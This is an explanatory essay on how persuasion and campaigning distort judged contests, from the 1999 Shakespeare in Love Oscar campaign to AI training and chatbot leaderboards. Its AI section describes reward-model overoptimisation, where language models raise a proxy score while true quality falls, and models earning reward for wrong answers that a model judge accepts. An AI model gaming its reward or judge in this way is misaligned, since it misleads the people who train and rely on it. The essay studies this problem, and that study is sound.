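# How contests decided by judges are won by persuading the judges: from awards campaigns to AI training and ranking

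## How a verdict can depart from merit

A judged contest is one in which somebody's opinion decides who wins. Literary prizes, research grants, film awards, figure skating and criminal trials are all judged contests, at least in part. A sprint is not, because a clock measures what the race is meant to reward. In recent years, AI developers have also come to depend on judged contests. They train chatbots on people's ratings of answers and rank the finished chatbots by users' votes.

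Merit here means the quality that a contest exists to reward, and a judge is whoever gives the verdict, whether a voter, a juror, a paid rater or an AI model. Nobody can measure merit directly, so organisers use the verdict as a proxy. It would be imperfect even if nobody tried to influence it, because judges get tired, skip entries and have tastes that have little to do with the stated criteria. A campaign is an organised effort to change judges' verdicts without changing the work. Ordinary errors favour different entrants from year to year, whereas a campaign favours whoever pays for it. People in film still argue over whether a campaign decided the 1999 race for the best picture Oscar.

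To say that a verdict can depart from merit, one need only assume that the same judges might have chosen differently if they had looked carefully at every entry and heard from no publicist. One could object that for something like a film award, merit is simply what the voters like, so a campaign that makes them like a film more also makes it a better candidate. But organisers do not usually act as if they believed this, since they write rules against lobbying and ask voters to watch the entries.

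### How campaigns change verdicts

At its simplest, a campaign gets the work seen. Judges in a large contest rarely examine every entry, and an entry that no judge opens cannot win, however good it is. A publicist who sends out copies, arranges screenings or reminds voters of a film that came out in January gives them information they lacked. This can make the verdict more accurate, because the judges consider more of the entries. How much it helps depends on who can afford the publicity.

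Framing means changing how a work is presented or described without changing the work itself. A label, a price, a famous name or a story about how the work was made can affect what a judge perceives, as can a confident tone and neat layout in a chatbot's answer. A good description may also help a judge notice something real, and it is often hard to tell afterwards whether it informed the judge or only swayed them.

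A campaign can also sway a judge by making her feel indebted, without changing her opinion of the work. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) isolated this effect in the laboratory. One participant, paid a fixed wage, chose between two products on behalf of another, the client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs, so the better one was usually easy to spot, and without gifts the choosers picked what clients preferred 92% of the time. In the main version of the experiment, one of the two producers could first give the chooser a small sum of money. The producer decided before learning how good the product was, so the gift carried no information about its quality. The experimenters also matched everyone with new, anonymous partners in each round, so choosers could not hope to earn further gifts by favoring a producer.

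When the giver's product was clearly worse, almost half of the choosers still took it, compared with fewer than 10% when no gift was possible. Withholding a gift also reduced sales. A producer with the better product made the sale more than 90% of the time in the version without gifts, but less than 60% of the time after declining to give one. The effect was smaller when choosers were buying for themselves, and in that case it disappeared if the giver's product was much worse. This is a concern for awards because jurors are always giving out somebody else's prize.

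Two common safeguards did poorly in the same experiments. Telling clients about the gift and the choice changed almost nothing. The results did not support capping the size of gifts either, since tripling the gift lowered the share of choosers who favoured the giver from 68% to 50%. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that choosers had come to expect the larger gift and so felt less bound by it. Giving choosers a share of the client's profit did weaken the gift's effect. In an interview for *You owe me* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, Schmidt concluded that some fields should abolish gifts altogether. The study's subjects were 740 Munich undergraduates, and a laboratory experiment cannot settle whether an experienced film voter responds to a lunch as a student responds to a token.

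Judges can feel pressure even when nobody gives them anything. Football referees decide how much time to add at the end of a match, and *Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) found that Spanish referees added less time to close games when the home team was ahead and more when it was behind. They showed no such bias in games that were not close. The paper attributes the bias to a wish to satisfy the spectators, because the size and make-up of the crowd affected it. *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (2024) confirms the pattern in more recent data. In games with a one-goal difference, referees added 13 seconds more on average when the home side was losing than when it was winning. That will seldom change a result, but these referees were trained professionals working in public under written rules, and nobody had argued with them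 about the merits.

Finally, a campaign can attack the other entrants, which economists who study contests call sabotage. In a two-way race, lowering a rival's standing helps as much as raising one's own. Attacking one rival in a field of a hundred is mostly wasted effort, because the other ninety-eight share the benefit. Attacks therefore make most sense late, once a contest has narrowed to a few favourites.

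### A contest with a hundred entrants

A simple model shows how much persuasion can lower the merit of the winner. Suppose 100 entrants compete, each receives a score equal to its merit plus its persuasiveness, and the highest score wins. Merit follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an entrant with a merit of 1 is better than about 84% of the field. Persuasiveness is independent of merit and also follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0. Its standard deviation, s, measures how much entrants differ in their ability to persuade.

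If s is zero, the best entrant always wins, so the winner's expected merit is the average highest value among 100 draws from a normal distribution. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws as 5.015 standard deviations. By symmetry, the highest draw is on average half that distance above the mean, or about 2.51 standard deviations.

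Now let s be larger than zero. Scores spread out more than merit does, because two sources of variation add together, and their standard deviation becomes √(1 + s²). The winning score is therefore 2.51 × √(1 + s²) on average. Only part of it is merit. When two independent normal quantities make up a total, each accounts on average for a share of any high total in proportion to its variance, so merit's share is 1/(1 + s²). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the same rule in their work on AI training. Multiplying the winning score by merit's share gives

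expected merit of the winner = 2.51 / √(1 + s²)

| Standard deviation of persuasiveness (s) | Winner's expected merit | Winner's expected persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

When entrants differ as much in persuasiveness as in merit, the winner is still well above average but clearly worse than the best entrant. When they differ twice as much in persuasiveness as in merit, the winner's merit falls to 1.12. A contest with only five equally persuasive entrants would produce a slightly better winner, at 1.16, than this one does with 100.

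A judge who knows all this can correct her estimate of the winner's merit, but that doesn't help her choose a better winner. If she sees a score of 3.55 when s is 1, she should estimate the entrant's merit at about 1.77. Marking down every other score in the same proportion leaves the order unchanged. To choose a better winner, she needs to know which entrants are persuasive.

The model also gives a rough estimate of when campaigns improve the result. Suppose that without campaigns the judges would look at only 10 of the 100 entries, chosen at random, and would judge those ten perfectly. The winner's expected merit would be 1.54. If campaigns got all 100 entries seen but introduced differences in persuasiveness, expected merit would rise to 1.77 with s equal to 1 and fall to 1.12 with s equal to 2. The break-even point is an s of about 1.3, so even campaigns that distort the judging a fair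 amount can produce a better winner, on average, than a contest in which most entries go unseen.

Much is missing from this. Real judges make random errors of their own. Entrants choose how hard to campaign, partly in response to one another, and sabotage ties one entrant's score to another's effort. The most consequential omission is probably any link between merit and persuasiveness. Studios may spend most on the films they think strongest, which would make the correlation positive. Or the weaker entrants may campaign hardest, having no other way to win. With a correlation r between the two, the formula becomes

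expected merit of the winner = 2.51 × (1 + rs) / √(1 + s² + 2rs)

For s = 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the winner's expected merit to 2.17, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 1.25. For s = 2 and a correlation of −0.5, it is exactly zero, the same as if the judges had picked the winner at random. Whether campaigns harm a real contest therefore depends on who campaigns as well as how much campaigning goes on.

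### Goodhart's law

The model is one case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

How badly a measure fails depends on how often extreme errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same arrangement as the contest above, where the measure equals the true goal plus an independent discrepancy. If goal and discrepancy both follow normal distributions, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. The correlation can turn negative if the discrepancy has a thick tail, meaning that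 enormous values occur far more often than in a normal distribution, and that tail is thicker than the goal's. When the correlation is negative, the higher of two very high scores tends to belong to the worse entrant.

For thick-tailed cases, the two authors give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. A measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 should not be used to pick fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Picking the top 1%, as a contest with one winner and 100 entrants does, requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few juries could hope for. Persuasiveness need not have a thick tail, but nothing guarantees that it follows a bell curve when one contestant's budget may be many times the size of the next. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where goal and discrepancy are not independent. The correlations above suggest that contests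 are likely to be among these cases.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about reasoning agents, lists four forms of Goodhart's law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional form, the proxy contains noise, so selecting for a high proxy selects partly for noise, as in the hundred-entrant model. In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. In the causal form, the two are correlated but the proxy does not produce the goal, so raising the proxy does not advance it. In the adversarial form, somebody with other aims learns what scores well on the proxy and supplies it. Campaigning is adversarial in this sense even when everybody involved is polite and honest, because the campaigner wants the prize whether or not the work deserves it.

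### Persuading a judge who reasons perfectly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that persuasion can work even on careful, unbiased judges. In its opening example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why, and she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

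With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones test positive, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones, so a positive result means an even chance of guilt. At even odds the judge loses nothing by convicting, and the example assumes that she does. Slightly fewer false positives would make convicting the better choice. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

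The judge has made no mistake. Probability theory requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% chance of guilt she started from, and they do, because the prosecutor leaves her certain of innocence in 40 cases and thinking guilt and innocence equally likely in the other 60. Since a verdict is all or nothing, the prosecutor does best by bringing as many cases as possible just over the threshold for conviction and using no evidence to push any of them further. The judge gains nothing from this evidence, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing it.

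A stricter standard of proof reduces the prosecutor's advantage but does not remove it. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt reaches some threshold t, above 30%, the prosecutor can achieve a conviction rate of at most 0.3/t. That is 60% for a threshold of one half and about 33% for a threshold of 0.9. In a later extension, Robertson finds that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, provided that he does not underestimate how averse she is.

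The prosecutor influences the judge by controlling what she gets to examine, and campaigns often have this control too. A studio chooses the clips and an applicant chooses the referees. Real contests are often less open than the example, because the prosecutor must report whatever he finds, while many contestants are allowed to test in private and show only their best result, as AI companies have done on one public ranking. A judge can treat silence as bad news, but only if she knows there was something to report.

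### Advertising as a signal of quality

An old argument counters that campaign spending can itself be informative, even when the advertisements contain nothing of substance. It goes back to a 1974 article by the economist Phillip Nelson. LibreTexts' *Advertising as Information* explains Nelson's view that what advertising conveys depends on whether a good has search characteristics, which buyers can check before paying, or experience characteristics, which they discover only through use. A dress has mostly search characteristics, while a tin of soup has mostly experience characteristics. Buyers can't check whether the soup is delicious before paying, so the advertisement's claim is weak evidence, but the money spent on advertising may be stronger evidence.

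Paul Milgrom and John Roberts turned the idea into a formal model in a 1984 working paper, *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, and then in a 1986 article. Their argument depends on repeat purchases. If a launch campaign costs $10 per customer and each sale earns $6, a good product that sells twice to the same person earns $12 and covers the campaign, while a bad one that sells only once earns $6 and does not. If buyers can see roughly what a campaign cost, they can infer that only a seller who expected them to come back would have paid for it, even if the advertisement doesn't describe the product.

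Advertising signals quality only if sellers of good products have more reason to advertise than sellers of poor ones. But a poor product is often cheaper to make, so each sale may earn more, which can give its seller the stronger reason to advertise. Lai and Ng (2023) add that a firm may go out of business before its customers return, and that allowing for this can push advertising up or down. They describe whether advertising signals quality in practice as still unsettled, nearly fifty years after Nelson.

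Campaign spending is a weaker signal of quality in judged contests than in markets that depend on repeat purchases, because a voter votes only once. The winner collects the prize and its benefits before anyone can be disappointed, so a campaign that wins with a mediocre film still recovers its cost. Spending can still carry some information about quality for two reasons. First, studios and publishers enter year after year and may not want a reputation for wasting voters' time. Second, if a campaign only gets judges to look at the work, and they then judge it well, campaigning is more profitable for entrants with good work. Spending is informative to the extent that judges examine the work it promotes. Where they vote on reputation or cannot check quality, spending favours whoever has the most money or wants the prize most.

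### How people and models judge AI systems

A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own it is an erratic assistant, and for most questions no formula can mark its answers as good or bad, so developers ask people to judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers first train the model on example answers written by people. They then have it produce several answers to the same question and pay raters to mark the ones they prefer. Training needs far more verdicts than raters can supply, so the developers use the raters' comparisons to train another model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose. The reward model gives any answer a score, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A cruder method, best-of-n sampling, leaves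 the language model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so with n at 100 it works like the contest with a hundred entrants.

In AI training, the reward score is a proxy for the raters' approval, which is itself a proxy for merit. For an answer, merit means something like being true and useful. An answer can score well even though raters wouldn't approve of it, and raters can approve of an answer that is false or unhelpful.

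Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the break between the reward score and the approval it predicts. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the score under optimisation went on climbing. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed the curve

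R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would have produced unaided, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. By twice that distance all the improvement has gone. The researchers settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

In the hundred-entrant model, which uses bell curves, stricter selection on the score always raises expected merit, if only slightly. Gao and colleagues infer that ordinary noise cannot explain the fall, and that either the errors had a different distribution or one of the other Goodhart processes was at work. Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better gold scores. Because the gold standard was itself a model, the experiment does not test whether human raters approve of the right answers.

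A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by votes. The best known, Chatbot Arena, opened in 2023. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them. A statistical method like the one used for chess ratings turns the votes into a rating for each model. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their match-ups that don't end in a tie. Hiding the names keeps brand reputation from influencing the vote, but an answer's charm can still influence it. The site has no answer key, and visitors may vote on questions they could not have answered themselves.

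Human votes are slow to collect, so developers also use model judges, which are AI models that grade or compare answers from other models or from people. The developer gives the judge a question, one or more answers and instructions on what to look for, and the judge returns a score or a preference. Model judges can mark exams, rank models on a leaderboard or supply the comparisons for training a reward model. Researchers can check a judge directly on questions with known answers. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts as right, is useful to measure because a model trained against the judge can earn reward for those wrong answers.

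## The 1999 best picture campaign for Shakespeare in Love

Members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, who work in film themselves, vote for the Oscars, and candidates have courted them almost from the beginning. In 1930, ahead of the second ceremony, Mary Pickford invited the voters to her home in the hope of winning best actress for *Coquette*, her first sound film, and she won. She served them a catered lunch, according to LAist's *Oscars Past*, or tea, according to Thorp (2024) in *Oscars 1999*. The studio RKO came up with the phrase "for your consideration" in about 1947 as a polite way to ask for votes, according to an Academy official quoted in LAist's *A Brief History Of The Campaign Industry*. Publicists for *Marty*, which won best picture in 1956, hired models to hold up promotional signs. By 1985 the backers of one film had spent more than $150,000 on the nominations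 alone, including the cost of soundtrack albums mailed to voters as gifts, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported.

Miramax, a distributor of independent and foreign films, turned these occasional efforts into a routine. Bob and Harvey Weinstein had founded the company, and Harvey, whom courts later convicted of sex crimes, ran its awards campaigns. Awards mattered more to Miramax than to the big studios because they could draw audiences to films that were otherwise hard to sell. To promote *My Left Foot*, about a writer with cerebral palsy, Miramax showed the film to members of Congress, and its star, Daniel Day-Lewis, went to Washington to back a bill on disability rights. Thorp writes that staff phoned Academy members to check that their videotapes had arrived and held a screening at a retirement home where some members lived. For *The Piano*, Miramax mailed booklets printed on parchment.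 Levy reports in *Oscar Politics* that Weinstein said the advertisements for that film cost $250,000, while his competitors said they cost three times as much. *The English Patient* gave Miramax its first best picture win in 1997.

### How Miramax campaigned

*Saving Private Ryan*, Steven Spielberg's film about American soldiers in Normandy in 1944, opened in July 1998 to rave reviews and large audiences. By autumn most people in the industry expected it to win best picture. *Shakespeare in Love*, a romantic comedy about the writing of *Romeo and Juliet*, did not open until 11 December. Its first industry showings reportedly went badly, and Den of Geek's *How Saving Private Ryan’s Best Picture Loss Changed the Oscars Forever* mentions a cool reception from voters. Crooked Marquee's *Harvey’s Hellhole* repeats a story that Weinstein asked why the audience at the Los Angeles premiere had been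 so muted, and an associate told him that the people there were rooting against him. According to Pulse's *Oscars Rewind*, he decided in mid-December to push the film for best picture, which left him about three months.

Miramax planned the cinema release around the awards. It opened the film in New York and Los Angeles, then added other cities as praise spread, so that the audience was still growing when the prizes began. The film won at the Golden Globes in January and received 13 Oscar nominations on 9 February, two more than *Saving Private Ryan*. In the week of the ceremony, Gumbel (1999) reported in *Show me the money* that more than half of the film's $70 million in American ticket sales had come since the nominations. Each new prize increased ticket sales, and Gumbel thought the growing audience in turn impressed the prize committees.

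Miramax employed a publicist who worked only on awards, to reach the voters directly. Scott Feinberg, an awards columnist at the Hollywood Reporter, says no company had done this in-house before. He also credits Miramax with the first private screenings in places where Academy members spent their winter holidays, such as Aspen. Voters there could catch up on a film that had only just opened, and would probably see it on a screen instead of on videotape.

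Donna Gigliotti, one of the film's producers, has said that Miramax staff gave her a list of Academy voters and asked her to highlight everybody she knew. She highlighted 300 names, and they told her to write each person a note inviting them to the premiere in New York or Los Angeles. She did so somewhat grudgingly. Hillary Clinton, then the First Lady, also came to a premiere. FandomWire says that Weinstein, a major donor to her husband's presidential campaign, had arranged for her to host it.

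Miramax also gave a party at Elaine's, a fashionable New York restaurant, to welcome the film's British director, John Madden, to America, although he had directed a film for the company the year before. Den of Geek reports that Academy voters got into trouble for attending, and Crooked Marquee reports that such receptions broke a 1997 Academy rule. The cast gave interviews for weeks. One publicist with a client in the film recalled that Weinstein would phone actors himself and make them feel guilty until they agreed to a morning of radio calls. Mark Gill, then president of Miramax's Los Angeles office, said that releasing the film was only the start, and that actors could expect three months of "shaking hands and kissing babies".

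The cost of the campaign is uncertain. LAist puts it at $5 million. Gumbel reported rumours of $15 million or more, against an average of $4 million for each of the big studios, and The Seattle Times' *'Love' Conquers All* (1999) cites press estimates of between $10 million and $30 million. But the higher figures also cover *Life Is Beautiful*, Miramax's other best picture nominee. They may include ordinary advertising too, since a television spot during awards season can reach both ticket buyers and voters. Baptist Press repeated a Chicago Tribune estimate that DreamWorks, the studio behind *Saving Private Ryan*, spent about $4 million on that film's campaign. If the $5 million and $4 million figures are right, Miramax outspent its main rival by only a quarter, and most of its advantage must have come from how it used the money.

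### The alleged whispering

People on the *Shakespeare in Love* side have confirmed much of this. Gigliotti wrote the notes herself, and Gill was describing his own company's demands. The claim that Miramax secretly disparaged *Saving Private Ryan* comes mostly from that film's side.

Miramax people allegedly told journalists and voters that *Saving Private Ryan* was remarkable only for its opening, the landing on Omaha Beach, and ordinary after that. Terry Press, head of marketing at DreamWorks, made the accusation in remarks that *It's Harvey Weinstein's Fault 'Saving Private Ryan' Lost Best Picture* (2018) repeats. She said that when she told Spielberg about it, he replied that he did not want to "get down in the mud with Harvey". Sasha Stone, founder of the website AwardsDaily, has called it one of the first whisper campaigns. Neither is quoted naming anyone who heard the remark from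 Miramax. Accounts also differ on how long the praised opening was. Press remembers 15 minutes, Thorp gives 25, and AwardsDaily (2013), which introduces the whole story with "supposedly", gives 45.

Weinstein denied it at the time and threatened to go to court over it. His denial carries little weight given his reputation, and he had an obvious motive, since the race was down to two films by February. But even if the rumour were true, it would be very hard to trace, because plenty of people could have admired the first half hour of *Saving Private Ryan* most and said so without any prompting from a publicist. Miramax may well have encouraged the idea, but nobody has shown how many voters heard it from Miramax or changed their minds because of it. Den of Geek states flatly that the whispering worked, but its only evidence is that *Shakespeare in Love* won.

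### Did the campaign decide the result?

On 21 March 1999, *Shakespeare in Love* won best picture and six other Oscars. *Saving Private Ryan* won five, including best director for Spielberg. Feinberg remembers gasps in the room.

The Academy never publishes vote counts, so the margin isn't publicly known. At that time each member voted for one of the five nominees, and the film with the most votes won. Gumbel puts the membership at 5,500. A voter who switches from one leading film to the other changes the gap between them by two votes, so if 60 of the 300 people on Gigliotti's list had switched, they could have overturned a lead of up to 119 votes, or about 2% of the membership. The notes alone could have decided a race that close, but not one the film won by 500 votes.

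Reports from the time suggest the result was less surprising than it later came to seem. The Battalion (1999) described a contest with no runaway favourite, and The Seattle Times said that *Shakespeare in Love* and *Saving Private Ryan* were widely regarded as close competitors. The Christian Science Monitor had named both as front-runners two days before the ceremony. Kenneth Turan of the Los Angeles Times had predicted a win for *Saving Private Ryan*, but later said that his article went to print too early and that by Oscar night he could feel the support for *Shakespeare in Love*. *Shakespeare in Love* had also won the Screen Actors Guild's award for best ensemble, and actors are the largest group in the Academy. Spielberg had won the Directors Guild's award for *Saving Private Ryan*. His film had been the overwhelming favourite in the summer, but by March it was one of two. The campaign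 may have caused some of that change, but so may the release of a film that people enjoyed.

Gigliotti believes that campaigning worked. She notes that Joseph Fiennes, who played Shakespeare, did not want to campaign and has no Oscar, while Judi Dench won one for a few minutes on screen. But Fiennes wasn't nominated, and Dench had been nominated for best actress the year before, for playing another queen. Geoffrey Rush, from the same cast, appeared on many talk shows that winter and lost. Ian McKellen also lost, after flying from a theatre in West Yorkshire to American television studios to promote *Gods and Monsters*. Mo'Nique later won after refusing to campaign. With so few cases, one can find an example for either view.

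The trade paper Variety (2018) took the opposite position in an anniversary article, suggesting that the losing studios probably invented the idea of a bought Oscar. It asked why the film had won only seven of its 13 nominations if money could buy the awards. This is a good argument against the claim that a campaign guarantees victory, but it doesn't rule out the more modest claim that the campaign moved some votes in a close race. Variety also isn't neutral, because it earns money from studios' awards advertisements.

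Some reasons to vote for the film had nothing to do with Weinstein. Michael Schulman, who has written a history of the Oscars, describes it as light, funny and clever, a relief after a war film. It is also about actors and the theatre, which Stone and Variety both consider an advantage because many voters were actors. Expectations were low because the project had been in trouble for most of a decade, and Variety thinks the surprise helped.

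The other nominees may also have hurt *Saving Private Ryan* by splitting its support, since voters could mark only one film. Three of the five nominees dealt with the Second World War: *Saving Private Ryan*, *The Thin Red Line*, and *Life Is Beautiful*, which takes place partly in a concentration camp. But *Elizabeth* may have taken votes from *Shakespeare in Love* in the same way, and voters who loved *Life Is Beautiful*, Roberto Benigni's comic fable about a father and son, would not necessarily have had *Saving Private Ryan* as their second choice.

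The campaign may have worked mainly by getting people to watch the film, which Gigliotti thinks was a large part of it. *Saving Private Ryan* had been in cinemas since the summer, so most voters had had months to see it, while *Shakespeare in Love* reached them in the last weeks of the year. If they saw it in Aspen or at a premiere and preferred it, the campaign improved the judging.

It is hard to separate this from the effect of the invitation. Gigliotti recalls guests at the Los Angeles screening thanking her for inviting them, telling her they had loved the film and promising her their votes. Her memory is hard to square with reports of a muted premiere, though people are often warmer to a producer who has written to them by hand. The guests may have been responding to the film or to a friend's kindness, much as the choosers in Malmendier and Schmidt's study responded to a small gift,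 and they probably couldn't have said which. Schulman thinks that no campaign can win an Oscar for a film nobody likes, and that campaigns help by keeping a film in the conversation. That seems right, but the campaign could still have made the difference between two films that many voters liked.

### What the public and later voters preferred

A week before the ceremony Gallup asked 1,025 American adults which of the five nominees they would like to see win. Gallup's *Public Overwhelmingly Favors "Saving Private Ryan" for Best Picture Oscar* (1999) gives these results, with a margin of error of three percentage points:

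| Film | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| *Saving Private Ryan* | 53% |
| *Shakespeare in Love* | 11% |
| *Life Is Beautiful* | 8% |
| *The Thin Red Line* | 7% |
| *Elizabeth* | 4% |
| None of these, or another film | 4% |
| No opinion | 13% |

Women favoured *Saving Private Ryan* almost as strongly as men did, and people old enough to remember the war were no keener on it than younger people.

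Gallup's 1999 poll shows that the Academy departed from popular opinion, but not whether Miramax's campaign was the reason, because the public and Academy members differed in much more than their exposure to Miramax's notes and invitations. Gallup did not limit its question to people who had seen the films, and far more people had seen Spielberg's. Academy members also had different tastes from the public in years when nobody blamed Miramax. In the contest for 1992, 34% of Gallup's respondents wanted *A Few Good Men* to win and 16% wanted *Unforgiven*, but the Academy chose *Unforgiven* over a field that included Miramax's *The Crying Game*. In other years, such as those of *Forrest Gump* and *Titanic*, the public and the Academy agreed.

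Two magazines later asked people in the industry to vote again. Entertainment Weekly's poll, published in early 2009, covered the six main awards for films from 1983, 1988, 1993, 1998 and 2003. Gawker's *'Entertainment Weekly' Oscar Recall Forces Gwyneth And Renée To Declare 'No Takebacks'* gives the number of voters only as "thousands" of industry insiders. The voters overturned seven of the 30 awards. The only change outside the acting categories was for best picture, where *Saving Private Ryan* replaced *Shakespeare in Love*.

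At least three of those seven reversals came from the 1999 ceremony. Besides changing best picture, the insiders gave best actor to Edward Norton instead of Benigni, as The Playlist reported, and supporting actor to Geoffrey Rush instead of James Coburn. They changed at least half of that year's six awards, but at most four of the 24 from the other years. Something was unusual about 1999, and two of the three awards had gone to Miramax films. But Rush was in *Shakespeare in Love*, so the insiders cannot simply have been punishing the film.

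In 2015 the Hollywood Reporter asked Academy members how they would now vote in past contests that had been controversial or close. The Guardian's *Crash burned* (2015) reports that "hundreds" took part but gives no exact number. They too preferred *Saving Private Ryan*. They also moved best picture from *Crash* to *Brokeback Mountain*, from *Forrest Gump* to *The Shawshank Redemption* and from *Rocky* to *All the President's Men*. One change favoured Weinstein, moving the 1990 prize from *Driving Miss Daisy* to *My Left Foot*. AwardsDaily (2015) cautioned that hundreds of replies may not represent an electorate of thousands. A random sample of 400 would be accurate to within about five points, but the people who answer a magazine's questions are seldom chosen at random.

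The larger difficulty is that re-votes measure present opinion. Many of the 1999 voters had died or retired by 2015, and newer members had replaced them. Those who answered knew which film had won and had heard for years that it should not have. Soon after the ceremony, the critic Jack Mathews complained that a great night for *Shakespeare in Love* was already coming to be remembered as an ugly fight. Someone who disliked Weinstein's methods could vote against them in a poll without consequence. Films also gain and lose standing for reasons the original voters could not have known. *Saving Private Ryan* changed how directors shoot war scenes, and *The Shawshank Redemption* became a favourite of internet users long after it lost.

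If merit in a film means lasting value, the two re-votes are some evidence of it, because the voters had hindsight. Nobody courted them with parties and personal notes, either. Entertainment Weekly's voters upheld 23 of 30 awards, so they were not overturning results at random. Still, any close contest has a fair chance of going the other way when different people vote on it years later, even if nobody campaigned the first time. The re-votes suggest that *Saving Private Ryan* has aged better, but they don't show what Academy members would have chosen in March 1999 if Miramax had not campaigned.

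### How competitors copied the method

DreamWorks had begun to respond to Miramax's campaign before the vote. Spielberg found campaigning vulgar, especially for a film about war, and refused to court voters himself, but his studio was more willing. It had withdrawn *Saving Private Ryan* from cinemas in November, before its first run was exhausted, and brought it back for awards season. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oscar's In Love . . . With 'Shakespeare' and Benigni*, DreamWorks complained to the press about Miramax's spending while increasing its own.

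After the defeat, Press vowed it would never happen again. DreamWorks's next contender was *American Beauty*, a dark comedy about a suburban family, and Miramax's was *The Cider House Rules*. *When the Gloves Came Off* (Nashawaty, 2019) recounts how DreamWorks took the star, Kevin Spacey, to the film industry's retirement home to charm the voters who lived there. At Christmas the studio sent cards from the film's fictional family, inviting guests to an open house at a Los Angeles restaurant where they could meet the cast. Levy reports that DreamWorks spent more than $774,000 on advertisements in Variety in the four weeks after the nominations, compared with about $350,000 for *The Cider House Rules*. *American Beauty* won five Oscars, including best picture, and Weinstein rang Jeffrey Katzenberg, one of the heads of DreamWorks, to congratulate him on borrowing Miramax's methods.

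Spending alone probably does not explain why *American Beauty* won. The film had been a front-runner since September, when it won the audience award at the Toronto festival, and it went on to win prizes from the directors', writers' and actors' guilds. Studios were expected to take out congratulatory advertisements after each win, so some of the spending was a result of the film's success. Nashawaty argues that it won because people loved it, whereas they only liked *The Cider House Rules*.

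DreamWorks was also involved in the next two best picture winners, *Gladiator* and *A Beautiful Mind*. Other studios hired consultants, and Feinberg says the central figures in Miramax's 1999 campaign now run campaigns at companies all over Hollywood. Attacks on competing films, or at least suspicions of them, spread too. Rival studios questioned the accuracy of *The Hurricane*, a film about the boxer Rubin Carter, and Nashawaty thinks this ended its chances in 2000. Two years later, hostile stories appeared about John Nash, the mathematician in *A Beautiful Mind*, but the film still won.

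Schulman calls what followed an arms race. If every studio campaigned as well as Miramax, none would gain an advantage, but all would still pay for their campaigns. Something like this may have happened among the large studios. A small distributor that can't afford consultants is worse off than before, although Weinstein had always defended his methods as the only way for a small company to compete. Gigliotti now says that campaigning is out of control and that she wishes nobody did it.

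## Whether spending and publicity predict Oscar wins

The 1999 race is a single, disputed case. To learn whether campaigns usually work, we would want to compare what every contender's backers spent with the results over many years. Studios do not publish those figures, so researchers have had to use estimates, counts of advertisements and articles, and traits of the films.

### What campaigns cost

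In early 2015 the film researcher Stephen Follows estimated in *How much do Hollywood campaigns for an Oscar cost?* that a winning best picture campaign cost about $10 million. People in the industry had given him the budgets of four recent nominees on condition that he did not name the films. Advertising took 53% of the money and screeners (preview discs for voters to watch at home) took 12%. One nominee paid $72,000 for a front-page advertisement in the Hollywood Reporter. The backers of another film mailed 54,000 discs, about nine for every Academy member, so most must have gone to people who vote on other prizes.

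The estimate has been repeated more widely than its evidence warrants. BBC's *How much does it cost to win an Oscar?* repeats it, along with guesses that the whole industry spends between $100 million and $500 million a year. Follows himself warns that it is hard to tell true figures from carefully placed rumours. He also quotes a 2002 New York Times report that, by some estimates, the most aggressive campaigns had already cost more than $10 million. Either costs hardly rose over the next thirteen years, or the estimate and the 2002 figure cover different expenses.

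In *Campaign Finance*, the journalist Joy Press (2026) reports hearing that $20 million is a fairly standard awards budget for a major studio, and that competitors suspected one studio of spending $60 million on a single film. Hardly anyone confirms such numbers, but Tom Quinn of the distributor Neon said that his company spent $18 million on *Anora*, the best picture winner of 2025, which was three times what the film cost to make. His figure includes ordinary marketing and distribution, so the awards campaign cost less than that. The Academy has grown from about 6,000 members to about 11,000, so a budget of $10 million in 2015 and one of $20 million now both come to between $1,600 and $1,900 per member.

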